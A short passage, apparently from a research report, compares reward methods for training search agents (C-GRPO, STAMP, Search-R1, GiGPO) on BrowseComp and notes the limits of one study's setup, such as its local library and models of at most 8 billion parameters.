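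On the longer BrowseComp searches described earlier, C-GRPO and STAMP each scored about 2 points higher than an answer reward at the context length used in training, according to their developers' own tests. Zhao and colleagues used a local library because live web search would have cost too much over the roughly 100 training runs their study needed. They also tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the tie they found between Search-R1 and GiGPO may not hold for agents that make dozens of searches.
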